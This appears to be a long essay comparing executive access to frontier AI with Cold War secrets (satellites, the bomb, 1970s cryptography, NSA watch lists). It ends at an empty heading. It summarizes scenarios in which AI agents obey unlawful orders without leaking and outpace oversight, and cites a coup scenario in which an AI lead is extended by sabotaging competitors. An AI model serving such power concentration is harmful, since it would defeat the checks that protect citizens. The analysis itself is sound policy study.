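# Does exclusive executive access to frontier AI differ in kind from earlier classified technologies?

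## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference in kind?

During the Cold War, the United States hid its reconnaissance satellites, codebreaking methods and nuclear weapon designs from nearly everyone, including most of its own legislators and judges. The executive branch held these capabilities. It consists of the president and the departments and agencies that carry out the law, including the military and the intelligence services. It now also uses frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and has had some of those models before the public did. Some legal scholars and AI researchers think this could give a president an advantage over Congress and the courts that satellites never did. Others think frontier AI is another powerful tool, which existing laws and committees can handle much as they handled earlier ones.

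### Three branches and their secrets

The US Constitution divides power among three branches, each of which can obstruct the others. Congress writes the laws and approves spending, the president directs the agencies that carry out the laws, and the courts decide whether either has exceeded its powers. In national security, Congress can also declare war, demand intelligence briefings and open investigations, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). Nearly all of these powers depend on information, because a committee cannot cut the budget of a programme it doesn't know about, and judges can halt one only if someone brings a case.

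The executive controls much of that information because it decides what is secret. Presidents have set the rules for classification since 1940 by executive order, a directive to their own branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). The order in force when that study appeared was the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It gives the power to classify to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other executive officials they authorize, but not to members of Congress or judges. An official classifying information must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. That damage must be "exceptionally grave" for Top Secret and "serious" for Secret, while any damage to national security is enough for Confidential. The order forbids classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking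 or prevent embarrassment, but executive officials are the first to apply that ban, even when disclosure would embarrass their own branch.

Congress has some power here too. It created a separate secrecy regime for nuclear information in the Atomic Energy Act, and it lets courts review whether an agency has properly classified a document requested under the Freedom of Information Act. In both chambers, the intelligence committee can vote to disclose classified material. If the president formally objects within five days, the committee cannot release the material on its own, and the question may go to the full chamber. As of 2023 the House had apparently started this procedure once, in 2018, and the president declassified the memorandum before the full House had to vote. The limits of Congress's power are unsettled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never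 ruled directly on them, though the justices have repeatedly remarked that the president's authority over such information comes mainly from the Constitution.

Congress is also plainly smaller than the executive branch. In a report on AI in the House, the Committee on House Administration (2024) contrasted a "lean" Congress with the "vast" agencies it oversees. According to the Brennan Center, Marci Harris, cofounder of the POPVOX Foundation, called one result an "interbranch" pacing problem, in which Congress falls behind the executive and so loses the capacity to act as an equal. The sums on the legislative side can be small. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, serve Congress's own research service.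 The Library's acting head told a House subcommittee that without such a platform Congress would be "left behind".

So the executive already knew more than its overseers before any of it ran on AI. The question is what AI adds.

### Frontier AI, and two ways of having it first

A frontier model is a program that a company trains on enormous quantities of text and other data, and that can then write, analyse, plan and program on request. One system does all of this across many fields, which is why the phrase "general-purpose cognitive labour" fits it better than "tool". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sorts the department's uses into three groups in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'* (2026). There is office work of the kind any large organisation does. There is intelligence, where an analyst who could review a thousand satellite images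 might review a million. And there is warfighting, which for Michael includes simulation and the design of new systems. A reconnaissance satellite contributes to the second group and somewhat to the third, and it will never write a job description. (Much of the Pentagon's early use was about that humble. Two months after the department opened its AI platform, 1.2 million of some 3 million eligible people had tried it, for research, documents and spreadsheets.)

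Exclusive access means use of a capability that no one outside a given group has in comparable form. Privileged access, which is weaker, means earlier, fuller or less restricted use of something that others also have or will soon have. The two are easy to confuse. In spring 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, held back its Mythos model from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. By May the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was testing the model, according to people who spoke to Defense One. Congress was getting descriptions through briefings. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies gave classified briefings to the staff of a House committee in April, while working to get federal agencies access to the models themselves.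 Anthropic executives later briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

The NSA's access to Mythos was privileged rather than exclusive, since Anthropic had also given the model to outside companies so that they could repair their own software. It looks exclusive only if one compares the NSA with Congress alone. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI separates access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders, and judges that government access is "neither novel nor necessarily illegitimate". RUSI is concerned about government-only previews under a classified threshold, which an executive order introduced on a voluntary basis in June 2026.

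The secrecy also covers something different. A spy satellite was itself secret. Under the 2009 order, information qualifies for classification only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so on its face a company's commercial model does not become a state secret merely by being powerful. The executive can still hide how it tests such a model and what it does with it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, objects to the secrecy around testing, arguing that companies remain nominally free to release their models but that this freedom increasingly depends on standards "devised in secret".

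### The two arguments

Both arguments here are reconstructions. Nobody named in connection with them has put forward the whole chain, and several of these people were writing about something else. The continuity argument runs:

1. Secret capabilities are a normal part of government. The executive has long held some that the other branches could not use or fully see.
2. Law governs uses, not tools. An illegal search is illegal whether an officer, a wiretap or an AI model carries it out.
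3. People called each earlier technology unprecedented too, and the constitutional system absorbed it.
4. AI spreads. What the executive has first, companies, legislators, courts and foreign states will soon have in similar form.
5. So executive access to frontier AI is an old problem in a new case, and the remedy is more of the oversight that already exists.

The first premise seems natural in Washington, even to an opposition politician who helps oversee the NSA. In May 2026 Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said of giving the agency the most capable hacking tools that "it would be insane not to do that" (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). He was treating early access as ordinary intelligence business. But he was talking about hacking and cyberdefence, which the NSA already does, and he also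 wanted the Commerce Department to have a part in AI policy. His remark does not extend to an executive that uses such models for everything.

Michael came close to the second premise in February 2026, while arguing with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that Congress, the president and the agencies should make the rules, not a supplier. His account of who may legislate is hard to fault, but it leaves open how anyone outside the Pentagon would learn that a use had broken the rules. A law restricting uses can be enforced only against the uses that someone is able to discover.

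The third premise is an induction, and its strength depends on whether the earlier cases resemble this one. Rozenshtein's history could serve either side. Lincoln ran a war by telegraph, later presidents reached the public by radio and television, and the presidency grew each time without taking over the other branches, but Rozenshtein expects AI to bring "structural transformation" instead of more such growth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the resemblance in general terms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns to apply, absent specific evidence to the contrary. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. They also provide the best support for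 the fourth premise, pointing out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. But their subject is AI and society, and they worry that attempts to confine powerful models to a few holders would concentrate control. A government that succeeded in confining them would be a counterexample to premise 4.

How widely access to AI is shared matters because AI strengthens whoever uses it, whether "a judge, a legislator, or a government agency" (*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). If all three have it, the balance of power among them may hold.

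The difference argument starts from what the technology can do:

1. AI is useful for nearly every task of government, where earlier secret technologies served a few.
2. It helps its holder to stay ahead.
3. It can replace people who might have refused an unlawful order or reported it.
4. It lets the executive act faster, and on a larger scale, than overseers can follow.
5. The existing checks on the executive work only because its secret advantages have been narrow, temporary, dependent on many people and slow enough to review.
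6. So exclusive access to frontier AI changes which checks can work.

Three legal scholars, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), give the fullest statement of premises 3 and 4 in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. Their starting hypothesis is that, without countermeasures, further advances in AI will probably empower the executive at the expense of the other two branches. In their account, AI agents would by default obey where civil servants might balk, would not leak, and could finish an action before a court could stop it. They also come close to premise 5, though they suggest only that the system's checks may rest on "technological assumptions that AI will displace". They do not oppose AI in government, and they note that it had not yet transformed the executive's work.

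The main source for premise 2 is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Forethought argues that a project with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them, and that automating AI research could by itself widen the gap. Forethought stated in April 2025 that its scenarios needed AI far beyond what then existed.

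Only some of these premises depend on exclusive access. An obedient AI workforce would remove the people who could refuse even if every citizen could rent the same model, and breadth of use doesn't depend on secrecy. Premise 2 requires a lead, and premise 4 partly does, because overseers with equal tools might keep up. The continuity side's best reply, that AI spreads, therefore answers only about half of the difference argument.

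### What "in kind" means

A difference in kind here means one that changes which checks on power can work, and not only how much effort they require. The power of AI cannot be the dividing line, because both sides can agree that AI is powerful.

Suppose a parent monitors a teenager's spending by reading the card statement each month. If the teenager starts buying twice as much, the statement takes longer to read. But if the teenager switches to cash, reading the statement more carefully won't help, because the purchases no longer appear on it. The parent needs another check, such as controlling how much cash the teenager can withdraw.

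A difference in kind does not require greater power, since cash in the example is no more powerful than a card. It does not require sudden change either, since a gradual switch over a year would end in the same place as a sudden one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues against them that a transformation can be slow and still be categorically different. A difference in kind means that doing more of the same will fail, though a different response may still work.

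Defining a difference in kind in terms of checks also fits how checks work in practice. Rozenshtein, quoted in DiNapoli (2026), wrote that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". "Always" is too strong, since courts have stopped presidents. But where a check depends on a practical fact, such as the number of people an operation needs, a technology can remove that check without any change in the law.

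### Five tests

The definition is too general to apply directly to a technology with thousands of uses. Five narrower questions make it workable.

1. Breadth of use. How many functions of government does the capability serve, and do they include the executive's dealings with the other branches, such as drafting legal arguments or answering a committee? The government's own inventory listed 3,611 AI uses across the executive in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). A count of that sort shows spread but not weight, and a thousand chatbots for form-filling would matter less than one system that planned investigations.

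2. Self-reinforcement. Does using the capability help the holder to enlarge or keep it? A satellite does not design its successor, whereas a model that does AI research might. The gain has to reach the executive, however. If it goes to the company that built the model, the advantage that grows is the company's.

3. Duration of exclusivity. How long is the lead, measured in months of progress and not only in calendar time? If the pace of progress doubles, a three-month head start is worth what six months used to be. A short delay can therefore be trivial in one period and serious in another.

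4. Dependence on human cooperation. How many people must take part before the executive can misuse the capability, and could any of them stop it or report it? This counts everyone in the chain, including a supplier's engineers as well as soldiers and civil servants.

5. Whether existing oversight still works. Take each check in turn (the briefing, the audit, the warrant, the budget vote, the lawsuit) and ask whether more staff, time or security clearances would make it effective again. If they would, the difference is one of degree. If the check would fail even with all of them, it is one of kind.

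The fifth test applies the definition itself to each check, and the other four identify reasons a check might fail. Adding up the results would therefore be a mistake. An extremely broad capability could threaten little if Congress had it too, while a narrow one could completely defeat a particular check. Each test has to be applied both to the access that exists in December 2026 and to the near-total exclusivity that Forethought fears, because the answers may differ.

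## How did satellites, nuclear weapons and secret codebreaking change the executive's power at home?

If earlier presidents gained little power at home from their secret technologies, history supports the continuity argument, which holds that exclusive access to frontier AI does not differ in kind. Satellites support this argument most strongly and nuclear weapons least. Two cryptographic discoveries of the 1970s, one British and one American, are the closest precedents for AI, because the agencies kept an idea to themselves rather than a machine.

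### Reconnaissance satellites

In August 1960 a satellite from CORONA, a CIA and Air Force programme, dropped a capsule of film from orbit, and an Air Force plane caught it in mid-air. That one flight photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 spy planes had in four years. *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations* (Richelson, 2012) reports that the first cameras could make out objects about 40 feet across and the last ones, from 1967, about 6 feet. The images were detailed enough to count missile sites and bombers, and later to check whether Moscow was keeping to arms treaties.

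In September 1961 the Pentagon created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to run the satellites, and kept the office itself secret. According to a 1963 memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the office's name was classified Secret and the existence of the reconnaissance programme Top Secret. Congress funded the programme mostly without knowing it. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001), by the NRO's own historian, quotes Melvin Laird, a congressman who later ran the Pentagon, recalling that only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the office at first. The money was listed under bland headings in the defence budget. In the 1960s the subcommittees nominally in charge of intelligence typically met five times a year, for a few hours, and most of their staff had no clearance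 to attend.

Many legislators preferred limited oversight of the CIA. One CIA official remembered that the agency "practically had to beg them to hold hearings", and Senator Leverett Saltonstall said there were subjects he would rather not have information about. Senior members of Congress also helped the executive keep secrets from their colleagues. In 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield and 31 colleagues proposed a joint committee to oversee the CIA. The Eisenhower White House and Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, both opposed the proposal, and it failed.

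The executive's advantage in satellite imagery lasted much longer over other Americans than over foreign rivals. The Soviet Union had working spy satellites by 1962 and China by the end of 1975. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson, 2012) traces how Americans outside the executive gained access to detailed images. The government launched its civilian Landsat satellite in 1972 but, for security reasons, limited such satellites to a resolution of 33 feet or worse. France launched a sharper one in 1986, and the Soviet Union then began selling pictures from its own spy cameras. President Clinton loosened the American rules in 1994, partly because foreign firms would sell such images whatever Washington did. In September 1999 a Colorado company launched IKONOS, whose pictures had a resolution of about 2.7 feet. This was 39 years after CORONA's first success, and a secret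 American camera had reached two feet in 1966.

The executive could also buy back some of its exclusive access to satellite images. After the September 2001 attacks, the government's mapping agency bought all of the commercial satellite IKONOS's capacity over Afghanistan, so that nobody could publish those images without official approval. In *Satellite Surveillance*, a study for Congress, Best and Elsea (2010) judged the government's own satellites to be still better than anything on the commercial market.

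The government disclosed its satellite reconnaissance slowly. President Carter acknowledged in October 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space. In September 1992, the Pentagon admitted the NRO's existence in a *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), and in 1995 the government released CORONA's pictures. For the satellite programmes that the government has declassified, Richelson's figures show that disclosure came 22 to 38 years after the programme ended, by which time anyone who had misused it would probably have retired.

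No president is known to have used a satellite against a political opponent, and it isn't obvious how one would, since overhead pictures of an opponent's house would be of little use. Satellites did photograph the United States, in part to test the cameras against places that engineers could measure on the ground. In 1977 one photographed the World Trade Center and Shea Stadium, for reasons that Richelson (2015) could not establish in *Overhead Imagery*. A commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller looked into the CIA's domestic activities in 1975 and found that the agency had supplied overhead photographs for maps, snow surveys, and studies of crop blight and the route of the Alaska pipeline. The commission thought a small share might have gone to law enforcement, which was outside the CIA's proper role. Best and Elsea note that the CIA had refused at least one such request, from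 Treasury agents who wanted infrared pictures of moonshine stills in North Carolina.

The best-known case of satellites touching domestic politics hurt the side that held the secret. In the 1960 campaign John F. Kennedy accused the administration of letting the Soviet Union open a "missile gap". On taking office, Laurie writes, Kennedy found that secret reconnaissance had shown the gap to be non-existent. Vice President Nixon, the other candidate, could hardly have said so in public without exposing the source. (The secret may have cost Nixon less than this suggests. CORONA had been working for under three months on election day, and the intelligence estimate that settled the matter came in September 1961.)

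Congress eventually intervened in the domestic use of satellites. In 2007 the Bush administration tried to move this work into a new office at the Department of Homeland Security that would serve law enforcement, among others, apparently without telling the main oversight committees. Congress withheld the money until the department certified that the plan was legal and Congress's auditors reviewed the certification. The Obama administration dropped the office in 2009.

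In 1994 senators said they had discovered that the NRO was building a headquarters for more than $300 million and had spread the cost across the general part of its budget. They froze $50 million and required that any intelligence building over $750,000 have its own budget line. The NRO replied that it had been answering the committee's questions for four years. Senator John Warner conceded that Congress had known about the building, and a member of the House committee said that some senators needed "to do their homework". Whichever side was right, a committee that looked for the figures could have found them. The existing check would have worked if Congress had applied more staff, time and curiosity, so satellites changed the balance between the branches only in degree.

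### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb was a different sort of secret because it was a weapon. In April 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the secretary of war in a memo that he expected each bomb to equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT. He added that the country's future would be "much safer" if it kept its lead. The project cost more than $2 billion, and its managers hid its purpose from nearly all the members of Congress who voted on its funding.

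Manhattan Project officials at first drew on funds that Congress had given the Army engineers for other work. By 1944 that money was no longer enough, so officials asked a few congressional leaders to hide a new sum. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. One senator learned of a secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even the office staff.

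*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) shows how the executive handled the rest. Patterson, the under secretary of war, had just told a House subcommittee behind closed doors that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Representative Albert Engel of Michigan did and threatened an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy the congressman "for the time being". The breakdown would have been accurate without revealing the purpose of the spending.

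But the project was too big to hide completely. It employed 120,000 people, Patterson wrote, and members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents. The War Department had turned away a Senate committee under Harry Truman that tried to visit the plutonium works in Washington state. Even as vice president, Truman didn't get the full story; he learned it only in April 1945, after Roosevelt died and he became president. Engel finally got a tour of the uranium plant in Tennessee.

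The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. American and British weather planes collected fallout from the Soviet test on paper filters, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Some senior officials still did not believe the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb until they saw further intelligence.

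The security clearance system that grew up around the atomic bomb gave the executive a power it could use in domestic politics, which the bomb itself did not. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb's design, after a hearing that examined, among other things, his opposition to building a hydrogen bomb. The decision removed a leading critic from the debate. The Energy Department voided it in 2022, long after his death.

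Congress created a check on the executive's nuclear power less than a year after Hiroshima, through the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act moved control of the bomb from the Army to a civilian commission and set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". No other secret programme had an overseer with such rights, and Mansfield modelled his failed 1956 proposal on the committee.

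The committee was well informed, but it did not act as a restraint. Its chairman in 1949, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and for most of its existence the committee wanted more weapons, sooner. The Act also let the president order the commission to give bombs to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary. Congress had secured a right to know about the arsenal but left the decision to use it to the president alone.

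### Did the bomb itself change the constitutional order?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills thinks that most of the modern presidency followed from nuclear weapons. In his account, the Manhattan Project showed that the executive could run a vast enterprise with hidden money, its own security force and almost no involvement from legislators. After the war, the bomb had to be ready at any hour and a debate in Congress would take too long, so the power to start a nuclear war passed to the president alone. Guarding the bomb and threatening others with it also required foreign bases, intelligence on the Soviet Union, security clearances and loyalty checks, all under the executive. The executive then carried these habits into matters unrelated to the bomb, such as covert operations and undeclared wars. Earlier presidents had given back most of their emergency powers when a war ended,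 but Wills thinks the bomb created a permanent emergency.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard literary scholar, puts more weight on the weapon than on secrecy. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Scarry argues that the Constitution restrained war by requiring Congress to declare it and a large part of the population to agree to fight it. A nuclear attack needs neither, so for Scarry the weapon is unconstitutional however openly the government runs it. The political theorist Daniel Deudney makes a similar argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). On this view, republics stay free by dividing the means of violence and slowing their use, while nuclear weapons concentrate violence and speed it up. Deudney calls the result nuclear despotism and proposes arms control as a remedy, because a president who faces no sudden attack doesn't need the power to answer one within minutes.

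Wills's account is hard to test because the bomb, the Cold War and the secrecy system arrived together. Three comparisons help to separate their effects.

Wills is probably right about the scale of the bomb's effect, but probably overstates its role in the origins of executive secrecy. Edmondson reports that the journalist Tim Weiner traces the "black budget", the practice of hiding secret programmes in public spending bills, to that single line of 1944. But according to Laurie's history, presidents were already using money they did not have to account for to Congress before the Second World War. President Roosevelt also issued his order on classification in March 1940, two years before the Army took over the bomb programme.

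The executive got the same buried budgets and handful of informed legislators for CORONA, which was a camera rather than a weapon. The U-2 spy plane was even better hidden. Laurie counts fewer than 350 people in government and industry who knew about it before the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. It seems that fear of Moscow was enough to make Congress look away. Wills can reply that the fear was itself largely nuclear. The panel of scientists whose advice led to the U-2 called its report *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, by which it meant an atomic attack. I doubt that the bomb and the fear of Moscow can be completely separated as causes.

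The best evidence that nuclear weapons were not what kept Congress out of secret affairs comes from the 1970s. Congress became less deferential to the president after Vietnam and Watergate, even though the country had far more warheads than in 1950. It passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, began requiring presidents to report covert operations in 1974, and gave each chamber a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and 1977. Robert Gates, a later head of the CIA, said of the earlier decades that the mechanism for oversight had existed and "what was missing was an interest in using it".

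Congress never took back any part of the decision to launch. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill in 2016 to forbid a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war, but Congress did not pass it. No such law could help much when the other side strikes first, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States. 535 legislators could not deliberate in that time, however many cleared staff they had.

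Wills's thesis holds for only part of the power it covers. The president's launch authority came from the weapon itself, and for responding to an attack it differed in kind from earlier powers, because Congress could not act fast enough to serve as a check. Most of the executive's other new power came from the Cold War and from secrecy, and Congress took back a good deal of it once it wanted to.

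*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to AI. Citing Deudney's later work with Devanshu Singh, it warns that an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, could end liberal democracy in the country that won the race. Whoever controlled a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over everyone at home, whereas the bomb gave presidents an advantage over foreign armies that was no use against Congress. The argument assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman adopt from advocates of a race and do not defend. The Modern War Institute doubts that the analogy with the bomb goes very far, because private companies lead in AI, some of them publish their models, and there may be no event like the first nuclear test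 to show everyone that the threshold has been passed.

### Two secrets in mathematics

Someone can invent a new method in cryptography just by thinking of it, without the rocket a satellite needs or the uranium plant a bomb needs. Twice in the 1970s, secret agencies knew something important about codes that university researchers did not.

The British case was public-key cryptography. Each user has two mathematically linked keys, a public one that anyone can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. Two people who have never met can therefore write to each other in secret, even over a tapped line.

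James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA and told nobody else. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea and a version of Williamson's method in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, rediscovered Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ's lead had lasted six years for the general idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. It made little use of the work in that time, partly because the arithmetic was slow on the computers of the day, and did not publicly confirm the work until December 1997.

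The American case was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use the pattern to learn about the secret key.

Designers at IBM knew of this attack by 1974, when they were working on the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, and the NSA knew of it too. The US government adopted the standard for unclassified data in 1977, and banks around the world used it. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept its design reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would reveal the attack and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the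 method in 1990, some 16 years after IBM found it. IBM's silence is an early example of a private company agreeing to keep secret a technical lead it shared with an intelligence agency.

Neither discovery seems to have served anyone against domestic opponents. The NSA did read Americans' messages in those years, but it got many of them by collecting telegrams from the cable companies. The secret lead instead led to suspicion. Outsiders knew that the NSA had advised on the new standard, which had a short key and contained tables of numbers that nobody would explain. Many suspected a hidden weakness. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and concluded, in a brief unclassified summary published in 1978, that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough.

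Biham and Shamir's work later showed that the tables were unusually strong against their attack, so that part of the secret had protected the public. But the short key was a weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. In the 1970s only a rich government could have afforded anything similar.

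The same intervention had therefore both helped and harmed, and for more than a decade outsiders could not tell which parts did which. The Senate committee had the clearances to ask, but two academics with no access to the secret settled the question about the tables. Congress added a more ordinary check in 1987, when the Computer Security Act made a civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA, responsible for protecting the government's unclassified computers, although the NSA kept a large advisory role.

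### What the cases give each side

This record gives considerable support to the view that exclusive access to frontier AI does not differ in kind from earlier classified technologies. No president is known to have used a satellite, a nuclear weapon or a secret mathematical discovery against a domestic rival. Each monopoly also ended at a time Washington didn't choose. Soviet physicists ended the nuclear monopoly, foreign satellites and the market ended the one in satellites, and university mathematicians ended those in cryptography. None of these leads reinforced itself enough to last. For example, knowing public-key cryptography in 1973 did nothing to keep GCHQ ahead in 1977.

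The argument gets less support from the claim that the system absorbed each new technology. Congress took three decades to catch up with the satellites, and did so only after scandals elsewhere had changed its attitude. The country adapted to nuclear weapons by accepting that there was no check on the most important decision, whether to use them.

The record also weakens the argument that the executive's advantage will fade as technology spreads. The Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly without giving Congress any more power. If anything, it strengthened the president, because a country that might be attacked without warning had more reason to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with one person. Commercial satellite images were different, because a congressional committee could buy them like anyone else. The spread of a technology helps restore the balance between the branches only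 when overseers gain access to the capability or to people independent enough to judge it.

The strongest support here for the view that frontier AI differs in kind is that these earlier secret tools did little damage at home mostly because they were too narrow. The law also played some part, as when the CIA refused to look for moonshine stills. CORONA could count bombers but could not draft a legal opinion or find the weak points in a committee's investigation, and the bomb was too destructive to use in any domestic quarrel. These programs also needed many people, which is how Engel's colleagues heard about the Manhattan Project from their own voters. A secret capability that was useful for ordinary political work and needed few people to run would have neither limit, and nothing in the three cases shows how Congress or the courts would cope with one.

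## Did signals intelligence already give the executive an advantage over its overseers?

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, is a stronger challenge than satellites or nuclear weapons to the claim that AI differs in kind from earlier classified technologies. Satellite pictures were of little use against a domestic opponent, but a president could learn a great deal from a record of a senator's telephone calls. The executive has used signals intelligence on Americans, including protesters, journalists and civil rights leaders, and it becomes more useful as the executive collects more.

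### How a foreign tool turns inward

In large-scale interception, an agency copies everything that passes over a link, such as a satellite channel or an undersea cable, because it can't know in advance which messages will matter. It then searches the copies for particular words, telephone numbers or names, and analysts read the results. The Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the NSA in 1975, compared the copying to a vacuum cleaner in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

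An American's call to Paris travels over the same link as a diplomat's, so the agency may already have it. The agency can spy on the American by adding a name to its search list, without planting a microphone or building a new machine. Each new link it intercepts yields more messages for every name on the list, and listing an organisation can bring in the messages of all its members.

In 1970, for example, the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals being arranged from public telephones in New York, but decided that it could not legally tap the phones. It asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits instead. A wiretap would have picked up calls from a few booths, while the NSA picked up calls from cities all over the United States, because telephone companies routinely sent calls to South America through New York.

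### Telegrams and watch lists

In August 1945, two representatives of the Army's codebreaking service went to New York to meet with the companies that carried most international telegrams. Military censors had read this traffic during the war, and the Army wanted to keep receiving the foreign part. The companies' lawyers advised against agreeing. The executives worried that the telegraph workers' union, which had often reported minor breaches of the communications rules, might report this more serious one. The companies agreed once they expected the attorney general to protect them.

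The NSA inherited this programme, SHAMROCK, when President Truman created the agency in 1952. Two of the three companies handed over nearly all their international traffic. At first clerks sorted the copies by hand, but in the 1960s the companies moved to magnetic tape, and the NSA could then search for names electronically. In the two or three years before the programme ended in May 1975, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

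A few members of Congress knew about the Pentagon's arrangement with the companies almost from the start. In June 1948 the Pentagon told the chairmen of both judiciary committees about it and asked for a change in the law to permit it. The Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously. The Pentagon did not want a debate on the Senate floor, so the bill went no further, and the companies kept handing over telegrams.

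The NSA had included some Americans' names on its search lists since the early 1960s, mainly to follow dealings with Cuba and threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army asked it for evidence that foreign governments were influencing the antiwar and civil rights movements, a request that a senior NSA official later called "unprecedented". Over the next six years, about 1,200 American names went on this watch list. Other agencies supplied most of them, including about 950 from the FBI. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017) reports that the list included the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy, the journalist Seymour Hersh and the entire women's liberation movement. The Church Committee found no sign of significant foreign control over anyone on the list.

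From 1969 the NSA ran the watch list under the codename MINARET and kept its own name off the resulting reports. It gave the reports no serial numbers and asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. The NSA said it was protecting its sources and Americans' privacy. But it did not take such precautions even with its most sensitive legitimate work, and most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless. The Church Committee concluded that the reports were handled so secretly because Americans were involved.

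The NSA had files on Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker, who both later sat on the committee, and on some 73,000 other Americans whose names came up in intercepted messages. An official NSA history, published by the National Security Archive in 2013, said that the agency had monitored the two senators' overseas calls and cables under MINARET. Documents that Burr published in 2017 show that the history had confused these files with the separate MINARET watch list.

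That is less sinister than a watch list, but the agency still had intelligence reports that named its investigators. When the NSA turned over its reports mentioning Walter Mondale, another committee member, it sent 22 enclosures with a memo by Lowman (*Documents Containing Senator Mondale's Name for the Period 1966-1975*). No public evidence shows that anyone used such reports to pressure a senator.

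The NSA dropped its MINARET watch list before Congress discovered it, partly for fear that a judge might rule on it. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the president needs a warrant to wiretap purely domestic groups. The next year, a senior Justice Department official preparing a criminal case asked whether any agency had intercepted the defendants, and so discovered the list. At least two earlier attorneys general had apparently known in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans and had done nothing. The attorney general now told the NSA that the list was of questionable legality, and the agency dropped it that autumn. Prosecutors abandoned the case rather than describe the programme in court, and no judge ever ruled on MINARET.

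The drug monitoring is even better evidence that law can govern a powerful tool. In late 1972 the NSA brought in the CIA, partly because it did not want to give Americans' names to the young military operators on short tours who ran its own listening station. About three months later the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, objected that the monitoring was law enforcement, which Congress had forbidden the CIA to do. The CIA stopped in February 1973, but the NSA, which had no charter from Congress, continued until June.

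### How Congress found out

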